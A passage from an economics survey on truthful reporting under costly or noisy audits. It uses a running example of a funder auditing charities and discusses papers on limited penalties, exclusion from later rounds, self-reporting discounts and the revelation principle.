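Giving all weak supporters the same weight loses information but requires fewer checks. If only the weakest supporter had the lowest chance of getting the policy, the principal would have to check every stronger claim some of the time to keep that supporter honest. If the principal raises the chance for a small group of the weakest supporters, few decisions change and the principal can check all the stronger claims less often. Erlanson and Kleiner suggest that the European Commission might likewise presume some efficiency gain from a merger even when the firms document none.

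### Checking after the decision

A funder may learn the truth only after the expansion, when it can no longer take everything back. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk study this case in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (2017). A principal gives a prize to one of several agents it cannot tell apart beforehand, then learns the winner's true value at no cost. If the winner lied, the principal can destroy a share k of the prize. One of their examples is a development agency that bars dishonest contractors from future work, as happened to a vendor that tampered with more than 55,000 food baskets meant for Syria.

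A liar keeps a fraction 1 − k of the prize. Every honest agent, however low his value, must therefore have at least 1 − k times the highest chance of winning that any report brings. In the running example, b ≥ (1 − k)u. If the principal always chose the highest report, an agent with a low value would almost never win honestly and would rather claim the maximum and accept the penalty. Agents with middling and high values would have to exaggerate too, and the prize would go to a random applicant.

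The principal therefore gives agents with low values a chance of winning. It also caps the chances of the best agents, because the higher their chance, the higher the chance it must give everyone at the bottom. With few agents and a severe penalty, the best rule is an auction in which agents bid their claimed values within a set range. Agents above the range tie at the top, those below it tie at the bottom, and the principal ranks those in between by their true values. With many agents, a single threshold replaces the range. Agents above the threshold go on a shortlist, a lottery adds some of those below it, and the principal draws the winner from the shortlist at random.

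For the two charities with values spread evenly between 0 and 10, the rules work out as follows.

| | Half recoverable | 90 percent recoverable |
|---|---|---|
| Best rule for two charities | Shortlist with threshold 5.86 | Rank values between 1.94 and 9.39 |
| Funder earns with two charities | 5.86 | 6.65 |
| Most it can earn with any number | 5.86 | 7.60 |
| Number of charities at which it earns this | 2 | 6 |

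When half is recoverable, a charity below the threshold joins the shortlist 29 percent of the time. Against a random rival, a charity above the threshold wins 71 percent of the time, and one below it wins 35 percent of the time, exactly half as often. The funder gains nothing from having more than two applicants, because a larger field makes an honest charity with a low value less likely to win, and the funder then has to lower the chances of the best charities in the same proportion.

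The model of Ben-Porath and colleagues has no tie at the top, because the principal checks high claims before awarding the prize and a liar gets nothing. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk explain that the timing of the checks alone does not cause the difference. The two models would be equivalent if the principal in their own model could always recover the whole prize and had to pay for checks.

Li (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Costly Verification and Limited Punishments*, assumes both that checks cost money and that a liar keeps part of the prize. The best rule sets two thresholds, treating all agents below the lower one alike and all agents above the upper one alike. The rule stops treating the top agents alike when there are few agents, and it becomes a shortlist when there are many. According to City University of Hong Kong's *Research Snapshots*, if every report falls below the lower threshold,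 the principal picks a winner at random and inspects nobody.

### The price of an honest admission

If lying would give low types some chance of success, honest reporting must give them one too. In the cases so far, lying could succeed because the principal checked too few reports or checked too late. Khalfan (2023), in *Optimal Allocation with Noisy Inspection*, finds that it can also succeed when the principal inspects every high claim before deciding, because the inspections are noisy.

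In this model, the agent has only a noisy signal of what his project is worth. An inspection costs money but reveals the true return, which the agent himself does not know. An agent with a poor signal may be tempted to claim a good one, because the inspection might turn out well. The best rule that uses reports divides signals into two groups, high and low. The principal always inspects agents who report high signals and accepts them if the return is large enough. It never inspects agents who report low signals, but gives them a small unconditional chance of acceptance.

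Khalfan sets the unconditional chance of scale-up equal to the probability that an agent at the dividing line would pass an inspection, which makes that agent indifferent between the two reports. Agents with worse signals are less likely to pass, so they prefer the unconditional chance, while those with better signals prefer the inspection.

In the running example, suppose the funder can inspect every project at a cost of 1, but the charities are not sure how their pilots went. Forty percent of charities think their project works, and 95 percent of those projects do. The rest think theirs failed, but 2 percent of those projects work. If the funder gives nothing to charities that admit failure, every charity claims success in the hope of passing inspection. The funder then inspects every project and earns 0.4 × (9.5 − 1) + 0.6 × (0.2 − 1) = 2.92.

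The funder does better by expanding 2 percent of admitted failures without inspecting them. Each expansion loses 9.6 on average, but only 1.2 percent of all charities receive one, so the total loss is 0.12. In return, the funder avoids inspecting the 60 percent of charities that would otherwise have asked for it, and earns 3.28.

This unconditional chance, b, is what the charity receives for an honest admission. It has to match the chance of expansion the charity could expect from its best lie. In the original example, b was 0.5 because half of all lies escaped the audit. Here b is 0.02 because one doubtful project in fifty passes inspection. The value of b depends on how the funder checks reports, as the next table shows for a funder that expands every project reported as "good" unless it has found the report to be false.

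| What the funder can do | Smallest b that keeps charities honest | Funder earns |
|---|---|---|
| No audits | 1 | −2 |
| Audit half of "good" reports before deciding | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Learn the truth after expanding, take back half | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Inspect every "good" report, charities unsure | 0.02 | 3.28 |
| Audit every "good" report, charities certain | 0 | 3.6 |

In the third row, the funder learns the truth for free.

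In Khalfan's model, returns can take many values, so the principal has another way to reduce the unconditional chance it gives agents with poor signals. It can raise the pass mark above the point where a project breaks even, which makes those agents less likely to pass. But the principal then refuses some inspected projects that would have brought a modest gain. It also inspects some agents that it would have accepted or rejected outright if it had seen their signals.

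If these losses are too large, the principal may prefer to treat all agents alike by accepting, rejecting or inspecting every one. If doubtful projects in the example worked 10 percent of the time, inspecting one would break even, while compensating its charity with b = 0.1 would lose 0.8, so the funder would inspect everyone.

### Never grading an honest agent too low

Some principals also want to ensure that honest agents do no worse than they deserve. In *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026) consider students who report their own scores on a home exam. The teacher can retest a few of them in class. Honesty must be each student's best choice whatever the others do, and no honest student may receive a grade below his true level.

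Competence runs from 0 to 1. The teacher chooses a cutoff γ and gives γ, without a retest, to everyone who reports that level or less. A student who reports a higher level t receives t unless a retest proves him a liar, in which case he receives −F. The teacher retests him with probability

(t − γ) / (t + F).

At this rate, any false report above the cutoff yields exactly γ on average, which every student can get by telling the truth. Meir and colleagues prove that if retests make no errors, then for any distribution of competence, no rule meeting their requirements can have both fewer retests and more accurate grades than the best cutoff rule.

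The drawback is that weak students receive grades they have not earned. Suppose competence is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a liar can lose only his grade, so F = 0. A cutoff of 0.2 raises the average grade by 0.02 and requires the teacher to retest 48 percent of students. A cutoff of 0.5 raises the average grade by 0.125 but requires her to retest only 15 percent. The trade-off is better when scores cluster. For the distribution of scores on the SAT, the American admissions test, Meir and colleagues find that retesting 20 percent of students keeps the average excess below 5 percent of the grade.

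The honest rule in the running example is a special case. If a good project should always be expanded and a bad one never, the protection for honest agents requires u = v = 1. The funder can audit half of "good" reports, so with no fine the formula gives 1 − γ = 0.5. The cutoff γ is therefore b, and the excess grade consists of expanding half of the admitted failures. A funder that insists on this protection gives up the option of refusing some unaudited honest claims.

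The guarantee is much weaker when luck affects retest scores. In the simplest rule that Meir and colleagues offer for this case, if a student reports t, the teacher retests him with probability t. Without a retest, he receives t + 1/4. With a retest, he receives twice his retest score minus 3/4, whatever he reported. His average grade is highest when he reports his true level, and it is then t² + 1/4, which is never below t.

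This protects honest students only on average. A student whose true level is 0.5 but who has a bad day and scores 0.3 on the retest ends up with −0.15. If competence is spread evenly, the teacher has to retest half of the students and still raises grades by 1/12 on average. She must also be able to give negative grades. Meir and colleagues suspect that without negative grades, no rule does better than a mixture of retesting everyone and giving everyone full marks.

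### Exclusion from later rounds

A funder that runs a grant competition every year can also punish a charity that lies by letting it keep this year's grant but barring it from all later rounds. The charity's expected gain from those rounds, W, then replaces the fine F. An audit after the grant deters a lie worth at most 1 when the audit probability is at least 1/W.

Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet (2025), in *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Distributional Information*, build a rule on this idea. In each of T rounds, a planner gives a resource to one of K agents and wants it to go to whoever values it most. Each agent privately learns how much he values the resource in that round, on a scale from 0 to 1. The planner does not know the distributions of these values. It can audit the winner afterwards and permanently excludes anyone it catches lying.

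Suppose every agent expects to gain 0.25 per round from staying in. With 100 rounds to go, staying in is worth 25 to him, and the planner needs to audit only 4 percent of the time. With 10 rounds to go, it must audit 40 percent of the time. Most audits therefore come near the end, and their total grows slowly with the number of rounds. A competition of 1,000 rounds would need about 27 audits, and one of 10,000 rounds about 36. In the last few rounds, an agent has so little left to lose that even a certain audit may not deter him.

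The planner in the full model must estimate what each agent stands to gain, but agents' reports may distort the estimates. Dai and colleagues let agents flag an estimate that looks wrong and design the rule so that it is in agents' interest to flag errors. They measure the result by regret, the total value lost compared with always choosing the agent who values the resource most.

Their rule has an equilibrium in which regret is at most of order K², regardless of the number of rounds, and the expected number of audits is at most of order K³ log T. They also show that regret must grow at least in proportion to K in some cases, and that low regret requires at least some constant number of audits. These lower bounds are below what their rule achieves, so a better rule may be possible.

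Honesty is not exactly an equilibrium here. If one agent always values the resource at 1/3 and the other always at 2/3, the first never wins by telling the truth. He would lose nothing by being excluded, so he might as well claim 2/3 and hope to win once before an audit exposes the lie. Dai and colleagues show that in their equilibrium such lies reduce total welfare only slightly. The funder's threat of exclusion is similarly weak against a charity that expects to close soon or has little hope of winning another grant.

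## When does punishing an honest report raise the principal's payoff?

In Border and Sobel's model, the principal charges some honest agents everything they own if no audit takes place. A funder that cannot charge fees can do something similar by refusing to fund projects that are reported as "good" but not audited, even though it knows that all such reports are true under a truthful rule. Whether this raises the funder's payoff depends mainly on the share of projects that are good. I assume for now that this share is fixed, so nothing the funder does affects how hard charities work to have a good project.

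### Refusing honest claims that nobody checked

In the running example with no fine, honest reporting requires b = (1 − p)u. A good project therefore gets an unaudited expansion with probability (1 − p)u, and a bad project gets one with the same probability. For this part of its spending, the funder gains nothing from the reports and might as well pick projects blindly. Raising u changes its payoff at the rate

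(1 − p)[10π − 10(1 − π)].

The bracket is what the funder would earn by expanding every project without any information. The funder should refuse every unaudited "good" report if that would lose money and accept them all if it would make money. In the example, the cutoff is π = 0.5. The table assumes that the funder audits half of "good" reports and always expands confirmed ones.

| | π = 0.4 | π = 0.6 |
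|---|---|---|
| Accept unaudited "good" reports (u = 1, b = 0.5) | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Value of good projects given up by refusing | −2.0 | −3.0 |
| Losses on bad projects avoided by refusing | +3.0 | +2.0 |
| Refuse unaudited "good" reports (u = 0, b = 0) | 1.8 | 2.7 |

At π = 0.4, the funder gives up half of the good projects but no longer has to expand half of the admitted failures, and failures outnumber successes. At π = 0.6, the same refusal lowers its payoff by 1.

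The dividing line also depends on the stakes. If a bad project lost only 5, expanding every project at π = 0.4 would earn 1 on average, and the funder should accept unaudited claims.

Refusal also makes the funder less dependent on audits. At π = 0.4, a funder that refuses unaudited claims earns 3.6p, so it profits from even a few audits and no longer has to check 36 percent of "good" reports to break even. Refusal is safer, too, if charities lie for no reason. When u = 0, a lie never brings an expansion, so if every charity with a bad project claimed success, the funder would only waste money on audits and still earn 1.5.

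This makes the charities worse off, because a good project's chance of expansion falls from 1 to 0.5 and a bad project's falls from 0.5 to 0.

### A limited fine calls for a limited refusal

The truth-telling condition implies that a fine on proven liars is enough by itself to deter lying when u is at most pF/(1 − p), so the funder can then refuse every admitted failure. Raising u up to this limit brings in more good projects at no loss to the funder. Above the limit, the funder must raise b whenever it raises u.

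When π = 0.4 and p = 0.5, the funder gains 2 per unit of u below the limit and loses 1 per unit above it, so it should set u at the limit, which is F for fines up to 1.

| Fine F | Best u | Funder earns at best u | Funder earns at u = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.3 | 1.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 3.3 | 3.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

With a fine of 0.5, the funder refuses half of the unaudited claims, but with a fine of 1 it has no reason to refuse any honest claim. Refusing honest charities thus substitutes for punishing dishonest ones, and the funder needs to do less of it when it can fine liars more. At π = 0.6, the funder should accept every unaudited claim whatever the fine, because increasing u raises its payoff even when b has to rise too.

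### Cutting an honest claim instead of refusing it

Without a fine, the funder in the example has no reason to stop partway, because its gains and losses are proportional to the chance of expansion. But many principals lose little from a small cut and much more from a large one, so they do better by spreading the cuts out.

*Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) studies a principal who gives each of n agents some amount of a good and can audit only k of them. Each agent wants as much as possible, and only the agent knows how much the principal would ideally give it. In one example, a regulator gives free carbon permits to firms, and only the firm knows how much it would cost to reduce its emissions.

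The best rule sets a cutoff θ for each agent. An agent who claims less than θ receives θ and faces no audit. One who claims more may be audited, and then receives exactly what he claimed if he told the truth and nothing if he lied. If no audit takes place, he receives an amount y such that

y(1 − Q) = θ,

where Q is the probability of an audit for his claim. The left side is what a liar would get on average by making that claim. No lie is therefore worth more than θ, which every agent can get by telling the truth. The funder's condition without a fine, u(1 − p) = b, is the same equation.

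Brzustowski and Erlanson solve a case with two agents, one audit and ideal amounts spread evenly between 0 and 1. With the loss function they choose, the cutoff is about 0.161, and honest agents fare as follows.

| Ideal amount, honestly reported | Audit probability | Receives if audited | Receives if not audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | no audits | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
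| 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 1.0 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

Every unaudited agent who claims more than about 0.36 loses the same 0.11. The principal audits larger claims more often because they are more tempting to a liar.

The principal chooses θ by weighing the same two losses as the funder. A higher θ gives agents with small needs more than they should have, but it lets the principal cut unaudited honest claims less. At the best θ, the extra loss on one side equals the extra saving on the other. In the running example, the funder always loses 3 on bad projects and gains 2 on good ones when u increases, so it sets u = 0.

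The cuts do not depend on a fixed number of auditors. Brzustowski and Erlanson show that as the numbers of agents and audits grow together, their model turns into the usual one in which the principal pays for each audit, and the principal still cuts unaudited claims. They also compare their rule with the best rule without random audits. Under that rule, the principal audits every claim above a threshold and grants it in full if it is true, so no large honest claim is cut. Agents just below the threshold still get less than they should, and the principal does worse overall than under Brzustowski and Erlanson's rule.

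### When audits blame honest agents

So far, only honest agents the principal did not check have suffered. But real auditors make mistakes. Suppose the funder's evaluators wrongly flag 10 percent of the honest claims they check and miss 20 percent of the lies. With p = 0.5, a "good" report can end in three ways.

| Result | Honest charity, good project | Lying charity, bad project | Liar's chance ÷ honest chance |
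|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Audit clears the report | 45% | 10% | 0.22 |
| Audit flags the report | 5% | 40% | 8 |

Let F = 1, and let the funder accept every unaudited claim. A lie goes unaudited with probability 0.5, passes an audit with probability 0.1, and is caught and fined with probability 0.4, so it is worth 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.2. The funder must therefore expand a fifth of admitted failures to make honesty worth as much. It earns 2.4, compared with 3.8 when audits are perfect. Of the 1.4 difference, 0.2 comes from good projects that the funder refuses by mistake, and 1.2 comes from bad projects it has to expand because imperfect audits deter lying less well.

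The funder can recover some of this by cutting u to 0.6. A lie is then worth nothing, b falls to zero, and the funder earns 2.8. These figures exclude income from fines, which would add only 0.02.

Refusing to expand a project after a given result loses the funder some good projects, in proportion to how often honest charities get that result. It also makes lying less attractive, in proportion to how often liars get it, and the funder can reduce b by the same amount as long as b is above zero. With equal stakes of 10, refusal raises the funder's payoff when the ratio in the last column of the table exceeds π/(1 − π). At π = 0.4, that threshold is 0.67, so the funder should expand projects that pass an audit, refuse those that fail, and refuse unaudited ones until b reaches zero. At π = 0.6, the threshold is 1.5, and the funder should refuse only flagged reports. Expanding flagged projects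 would raise the funder's payoff only if more than eight projects in nine were good.

Yet every charity that the evaluators flag is honest, since the rule has removed any reason to lie. At π = 0.4, the flagged charities are 2 percent of all charities. The funder knows they have good projects but still denies them funding and fines them.

If the funder pardoned them all and expanded their projects, a liar could expect the same pardon, and audits would no longer deter anyone. With u = 1, the funder would have to expand every admitted failure too, and would lose 2.2. Waiving only the fine would also reduce the funder's payoff, from 2.8 to 1.0, because its best option would then be to refuse all unaudited claims and expand a tenth of admitted failures.

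### Mistaken punishment over time

Ravikumar and Zhang (2011), in *Optimal Auditing and Insurance in a Dynamic Model of Tax Compliance*, study these mistakes in a principal-agent relationship that lasts many years. A taxpayer starts with a low income and at some random date moves permanently to a high one, which he can hide. Audits cost money and sometimes label a low-income taxpayer as a high-income one, but never the reverse. Ravikumar and Zhang note that an investor has a similar problem with an entrepreneur who may hide that his invention works to keep drawing funds.

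The best scheme runs in cycles. At first, the tax authority promises not to audit a taxpayer who reports a low income. To discourage him from hiding a rise in income, it treats him worse the longer he reports a low one, which also hurts taxpayers whose income really is low. After a fixed time, the authority starts auditing at random. If an audit clears the taxpayer, the authority rewards him, removes the accumulated hardship and begins a new cycle. If the audit flags him, the authority punishes him and keeps him subject to random audits. An honest taxpayer may therefore be punished several times before an audit clears him.

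With perfect audits, the authority could follow Becker's logic and combine very rare audits with an infinite penalty. If audits make errors, honest taxpayers sometimes bear the penalty. The authority has promised each taxpayer a certain level of lifetime welfare, so it has to make up for mistaken punishments in some other way, which is impossible if the penalty is infinite. Ravikumar and Zhang give a different reason why errors rule out this scheme: the authority cannot be certain that a flagged taxpayer has lied. But if the scheme keeps everyone honest, the authority can be certain that any taxpayer it flags told the truth.

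The running example has no such promise, so large fines remain attractive there even with errors. With a fine of 99, the funder could keep charities honest by auditing 1.25 percent of "good" reports, and would earn 3.99. An honest charity with a good project would have about one chance in 800 of paying the fine, an average loss of about 0.12. Perfect audits would eliminate this loss, but larger fines with rarer audits would not reduce it. Errors therefore limit the fine only if the funder has to care about what honest charities lose.

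### Punishing where it costs the principal least

A principal that cannot audit may still gain by punishing honest reports. Best, Quigley and colleagues (2026), in *Divide and Confer*, consider a receiver who must accept or reject a proposal after hearing from several senders. Each sender knows one piece of the proposal's value, and the pieces are independent, so the receiver can't check one report against another. All the senders are biased towards acceptance, and there are no payments.

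In their example with two senders, each piece is worth −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. The receiver's gain from accepting is the sum of the two pieces, and each sender's gain is that sum plus 3. A single sender who knew both pieces would always want acceptance, so the receiver would learn nothing and earn 0. With two senders, the receiver can do better under either of these rules.

| Reports | Receiver's gain if accepted | Chance of acceptance, simple rule | Chance of acceptance, best rule |
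|---|---|---|---|
| Total below 0 | −1 or −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 3/7 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 5/7 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Receiver's average payoff | | 4/27 ≈ 0.148 | 10/63 ≈ 0.159 |

Under the simple rule, a sender who raises his report by 1 gains 2 if the true total is −1, because the proposal passes when it would have failed. If the true total is 0, the lie lowers the chance of acceptance from 1 to 1/3, so he loses two thirds of 3, which is also 2. He considers the two cases equally likely, so he expects to gain nothing by lying.

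The best rule depends on each sender's report as well as on the total. The receiver often rejects two reports of 0, which discourages senders with −1 from claiming 0. She loses nothing by doing this, because accepting would gain her nothing. She also always rejects two reports of 1, even though this is the best possible proposal for everyone if the reports are honest.

With a very large number of senders, the best rule simplifies to accepting proposals in a middle range and rejecting both poor and exceptionally good ones. For instance, suppose the receiver's gain from accepting follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each sender gains 1 more than she does. The conditions that Best and colleagues derive then imply that she should accept when the reported gain is between −0.51 and 1.96.

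The principal rejects about the best 2.5 percent of proposals, which lowers her average payoff by 0.06. This lets her also reject proposals with gains between −1 and −0.51, which the senders want and she does not, and that raises her average payoff by 0.11. She earns 0.29 on average, compared with 0.24 if she let the senders decide and 0.40 if she knew the truth.

Best and colleagues explain that the receiver should punish the highest totals because they are rare when everyone is honest, and exaggeration raises their probability by a much larger proportion than it raises the probability of ordinary totals. Senders also value acceptance most at these totals. Punishing them therefore deters a lot of exaggeration for each good proposal the receiver gives up. The funder has the same reason to refuse flagged reports before unaudited ones, since a liar is eight times as likely as an honest charity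 to be flagged and no more likely to go unaudited.

This argument depends on the shape of the distribution. The receiver loses little by punishing the highest reports because the tail of a normal distribution thins out quickly. With a few fat-tailed sources of uncertainty, very good news would be weaker evidence of exaggeration, and rejecting it would reduce the receiver's payoff more.

### Fairness and credibility

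Brzustowski and Erlanson concede that giving equally honest firms different amounts "may appear blatantly unfair at first glance". They suggest seeing it as a graduated system in which firms that request more receive more, but a firm can receive the full amount only if it is audited. They add that people have defended lotteries for research grants as a step towards greater fairness.

How the funder describes the rule does matter. With no fine and π = 0.4, the funder could announce that it will expand only projects its own evaluators have tested, and that it will choose half of the applicants for testing by lot. This is the u = 0 rule, but few charities would call it a punishment for honesty, because they would all have the same chance of being tested, and a charity that wasn't chosen could see that the funder hadn't judged its project.

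The same defence doesn't work for a charity that the evaluators have wrongly flagged. It has been audited, and the funder believes it told the truth, yet it pays a fine meant for liars. One remedy is to audit every flagged report a second time and punish the charity only if both audits flag it. If the errors are independent, this reduces the share of audited honest charities that are wrongly punished from 10 percent to 1 percent.

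But the appeal also gives liars a second chance. Only 64 percent of audited lies fail both audits, down from the 80 percent that failed the single audit. To keep b at zero, the funder has to cut u from 0.6 to 0.28, and its payoff falls from 2.8 to 2.32, including the cost of the extra audits. The average payoff of honest charities with good projects also falls, from 0.70 to 0.63, because they gain less from the second audit than they lose from the lower u when they aren't audited. The appeal protects a few honest charities at the expense of the others, whereas a better first audit would help both sides.

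The funder's promise must also be credible, because refusals deter lies only if charities expect the funder to carry them out. When an unaudited "good" report arrives under a truthful rule, the funder knows that expanding the project would bring in 10, so it is tempted to break its promise to refuse. It is just as tempted to relent when an audit flags a report.

Khalfan says his principal may also need strong commitment to refuse projects that an inspection has shown to be above break-even. When Khalfan relaxes the commitment assumption, the principal refuses fewer good projects after inspection but funds more poor ones without inspecting them, and ends up worse off. Announcing a lottery for evaluations helps with unaudited claims, because the funder would have to break a public rule to expand an untested project, but it doesn't stop the funder from pardoning a charity it knows to be innocent.

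### When dishonest reports serve the principal better

In the funder's problem, no rule that leads charities to lie can beat the best truthful rule. This follows from the usual revelation principle, and Erlanson and Kleiner prove a version of it for error-free but costly audits. The funder refuses honest claims to keep charities honest. In other settings, a principal can gain by treating honest agents badly so that they lie.

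Gan, Ghosh and Teh (2024), in *Persuading a Credible Agent*, give an example with a "credible" agent, meaning that once he has claimed a type, he acts as that type would. The principal knows which of two equally likely states is true. The agent reports his type, the principal decides how much to reveal about the state, and the agent then picks one of four actions. Two of these actions, c and d, give the principal a payoff of 1, and the other two give her nothing. An agent of type 2 prefers c or d, and an agent of type 1 prefers the others.

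If all agents report truthfully, the principal earns 1 only from those of type 2. If a tenth of agents are type 2, she earns 0.1 per agent on average.

The principal can earn 1 every time by revealing the state to anyone who claims to be type 2 and telling everyone else nothing. If an agent of type 1 reports his type honestly, he has to guess the state, and his best action is worth 2.5 to him. If he claims to be type 2, he learns the state and picks the better of c and d, which is worth 3. He therefore lies and then has to act as the principal wants, so she gains by withholding information from agents who honestly report type 1.

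The proof of the revelation principle fails here. In the usual setting, a report is only a message, so Myerson's mediator can replace a lie with the truth and keep everything else the same. Here, the lie also restricts what the agent can do next, and replacing it removes the restriction. If the mediator told the lie for him, the agent would still learn the state, but he would have reported type 1 and would be free to act as type 1, so the principal would earn nothing from him.

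Gan and colleagues recover a form of the principle by adding stages. The principal may first reveal something about the state and then ask the agent a non-binding question. The agent commits to a type only after that. Under the best rule of this kind, the agent reveals his true type in his non-binding answer but may still commit to the other type. The extra stages can also raise the principal's payoff, and they make the best rule much easier to compute.

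The principal can also benefit from lies for other reasons. *Score-based mechanisms (2024)* describes a model by Lacker and Weinberg (1989) in which agents who share a risk can falsify what happened at a cost. The best contract that prevents falsification may do worse than one that allows some of it. In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration (2026)*, the revelation principle holds, but the truthful version of the best rule requires a charge whenever the principal approves an agent. A principal that cannot impose this charge has to accept inflated reports if it wants to distinguish between agents at all. Under certain conditions, its decisions are still as good as they would be if it could use any rule.

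A truthful rule can also give the principal less than she expects because it has a second, worse equilibrium. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, gives an example in which two agents each want to do what the other does, so both telling the truth is an equilibrium and so is both lying. The principal can remove the bad equilibrium by adding a third message that an agent would rather send than lie, but would not send in place of the truth. Nobody ever sends this message, yet no rule that lets agents report only their types does as well. Whitmeyer proves that a principal can always restrict herself to truthful rules only if she expects agents to play the equilibrium she likes best. If she can use money freely, and everyone's payoff is the value of the outcome plus or minus any payment, she can make honesty the only equilibrium at almost no cost.

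## How should an honest admission of failure be treated when effort matters?

So far the funder has taken the share of good projects as given. If the charity's work affects that share, expanding projects after an admitted failure has a second drawback. A charity that is likely to get its expansion even after a failed pilot has less reason to make the pilot succeed.

Suppose the charity chooses, before the pilot starts, whether to make an effort the funder can't see. Effort lowers the charity's payoff by 0.2, where an expansion is worth 1, and raises the chance of a good project from 0.2 to 0.6. The charity then learns how the pilot went and reports as before. The funder expands the project after every "good" report that an audit does not refute, so u = v = 1. When the charity is indifferent between two choices, assume it makes the one the funder prefers.

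### The range that preserves both honesty and effort

An honest charity gets 1 from a good project and b from a bad one. Effort makes a good project more likely by 0.4, so it is worth 0.4(1 − b) to the charity. That covers the cost of 0.2 only if

b ≤ 0.5.

Honesty sets a lower limit. With u = 1, the truth-telling condition becomes

b ≥ 1 − p(1 + F).

A value of b can satisfy both conditions only if p(1 + F) ≥ 0.5. With p = 0.5 and no fine, only b = 0.5 satisfies both.

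| b | What charities do | Share of good projects | Funder earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | No effort, honest reports | 0.2 | −2.9 |
| 0.5 | Effort, honest reports | 0.6 | 3.7 |
| 0 | Effort, false reports | 0.6 | 3.5 |

Cutting b from 0.6 to 0.5 restores effort and raises the funder's payoff by 6.6. Cutting it further leads charities to lie about failure but doesn't increase their effort, because a charity with a bad project can always claim success. That claim is worth 0.5 to the charity here, so a failed pilot is worth at least 0.5 however the funder treats those who admit failure.

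Too much leniency hurts the funder more than too little. When the share of good projects was fixed, raising b to 0.51 as a margin against lying lowered the funder's payoff by 0.06. When the share depends on effort, the same margin removes the charities' reason to make an effort, and the funder's payoff falls from 3.7 to about −2.2. The drop is this abrupt only because every charity in the example has the same cost of effort. If costs varied, a little extra leniency would make only a few charities stop trying.

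Fining proven liars widens the range of b that preserves both honesty and effort. With F = 0.5, a lie is worth only 0.25 to the charity, so any b from 0.25 to 0.5 works. The funder earns the most, 4.7, at b = 0.25, because it expands fewer failures. At b = 0.3 it would earn 4.5, but the charity would be strictly better off working and telling the truth.

If the funder can neither fine liars nor audit half of the "good" reports, refusing unaudited claims will not help it motivate effort. Lowering u reduces the value of a lie and the value of a good project by the same amount. The gap between what good and bad projects earn under honest reporting can never exceed p(1 + F), and effort requires a gap of 0.5. Without fines, a funder that can audit only 40 percent of "good" reports therefore gets no effort. Its best option is to expand only confirmed projects, which earns it 0.72. With audits at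 50 percent it would earn 3.7, so here audits add far more value by inducing effort than by catching bad projects.

### A discount that leaves deterrence unchanged

The lower limit on b follows a rule for confessions from the economics of law enforcement. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) propose that a regulator charge people who report their own harmful acts the expected sanction for keeping quiet, or slightly less. If silence brings a sanction s with probability p, someone who confesses should pay ps for certain. The expected sanction is then the same whether or not the person confesses, so the option to confess gives nobody a new reason to commit the act.

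Suppose 1,000 factories could each save money by dumping waste, with savings spread evenly from 0 to 100. The fine for dumping is 200, and the regulator inspects a quarter of the factories at a cost of 8 per inspection. A factory that dumps expects to pay 50, so only those that would save more than 50 do it. Now suppose factories can confess and pay 50.

| | No self-reporting | Confess and pay 50 |
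|---|---|---|
| Factories that dump | 500 | 500 |
| Inspections | 250 | 125 |
| Cost of inspections | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Number of fines | 125 | 500 |
| Total fines | 25,000 | 25,000 |

The regulator saves half of its inspection costs because it doesn't need to inspect factories that confess. It must still inspect a quarter of the others, even though they are all innocent, because otherwise the dumpers would stop confessing.

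The right discount in this example is 75 percent. It should be larger when the regulator is less likely to find out by itself. Kaplow and Shavell conclude that the discount should be large for someone who confesses before the police have much evidence and small once the case is nearly complete. They think actual discounts are often too small to make confession worthwhile.

Partial confessions need separate treatment because a factory guilty of dumping might confess to a lesser offence instead. If confessing to the lesser offence costs 20, the regulator can prevent this by inspecting a sixth of the factories that do so. A dumper who confesses to the lesser offence then pays 20 at once and has a one-in-six chance of paying another 180, which comes to 50 on average. In the general version of the model, people who report nothing are inspected most often, and only those who confess to the most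 heavily sanctioned acts are never inspected.

Inspection errors strengthen the case for self-reporting. If inspectors miss a fifth of the dumpers they check, the regulator has to inspect about 31 percent of silent factories to keep the expected fine at 50. Each confession then saves more inspections than it would if inspectors caught every dumper they checked.

The saving disappears when collecting fines is expensive, because the regulator collects 500 small fines instead of 125 large ones. If each collection costs more than about 2.67, the extra cost exceeds the 1,000 saved on inspections. Malik (1993), in *Self-Reporting and the Design of Policies for Regulating Stochastic Pollution*, identifies the same trade-off for polluters whose emissions depend partly on luck. Self-reporting means fewer audits but more frequent penalties, so a regulator should not require it when penalties are expensive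 to impose and audits are cheap. Self-reporting also saves little where one officer watches many people at once. For example, a driver who confessed to speeding would not reduce the number of police needed on the road.

Offenders also differ in how likely they are to get caught, which is a harder problem. A factory that puts its chances at 10 percent expects to pay 20 and won't come forward to pay 50. The regulator could attract it by lowering the charge to 20, but then any factory could dump and pay only 20, and 800 would dump instead of 500. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025) show that where deterrence is already weak and misconduct is profitable, discounts for companies that report themselves can increase the harm by making misconduct more profitable still. This is consistent with Kaplow and Shavell, whose discount keeps the expected sanction constant, but a regulator can't set that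 discount for everyone without knowing each offender's chance of detection.

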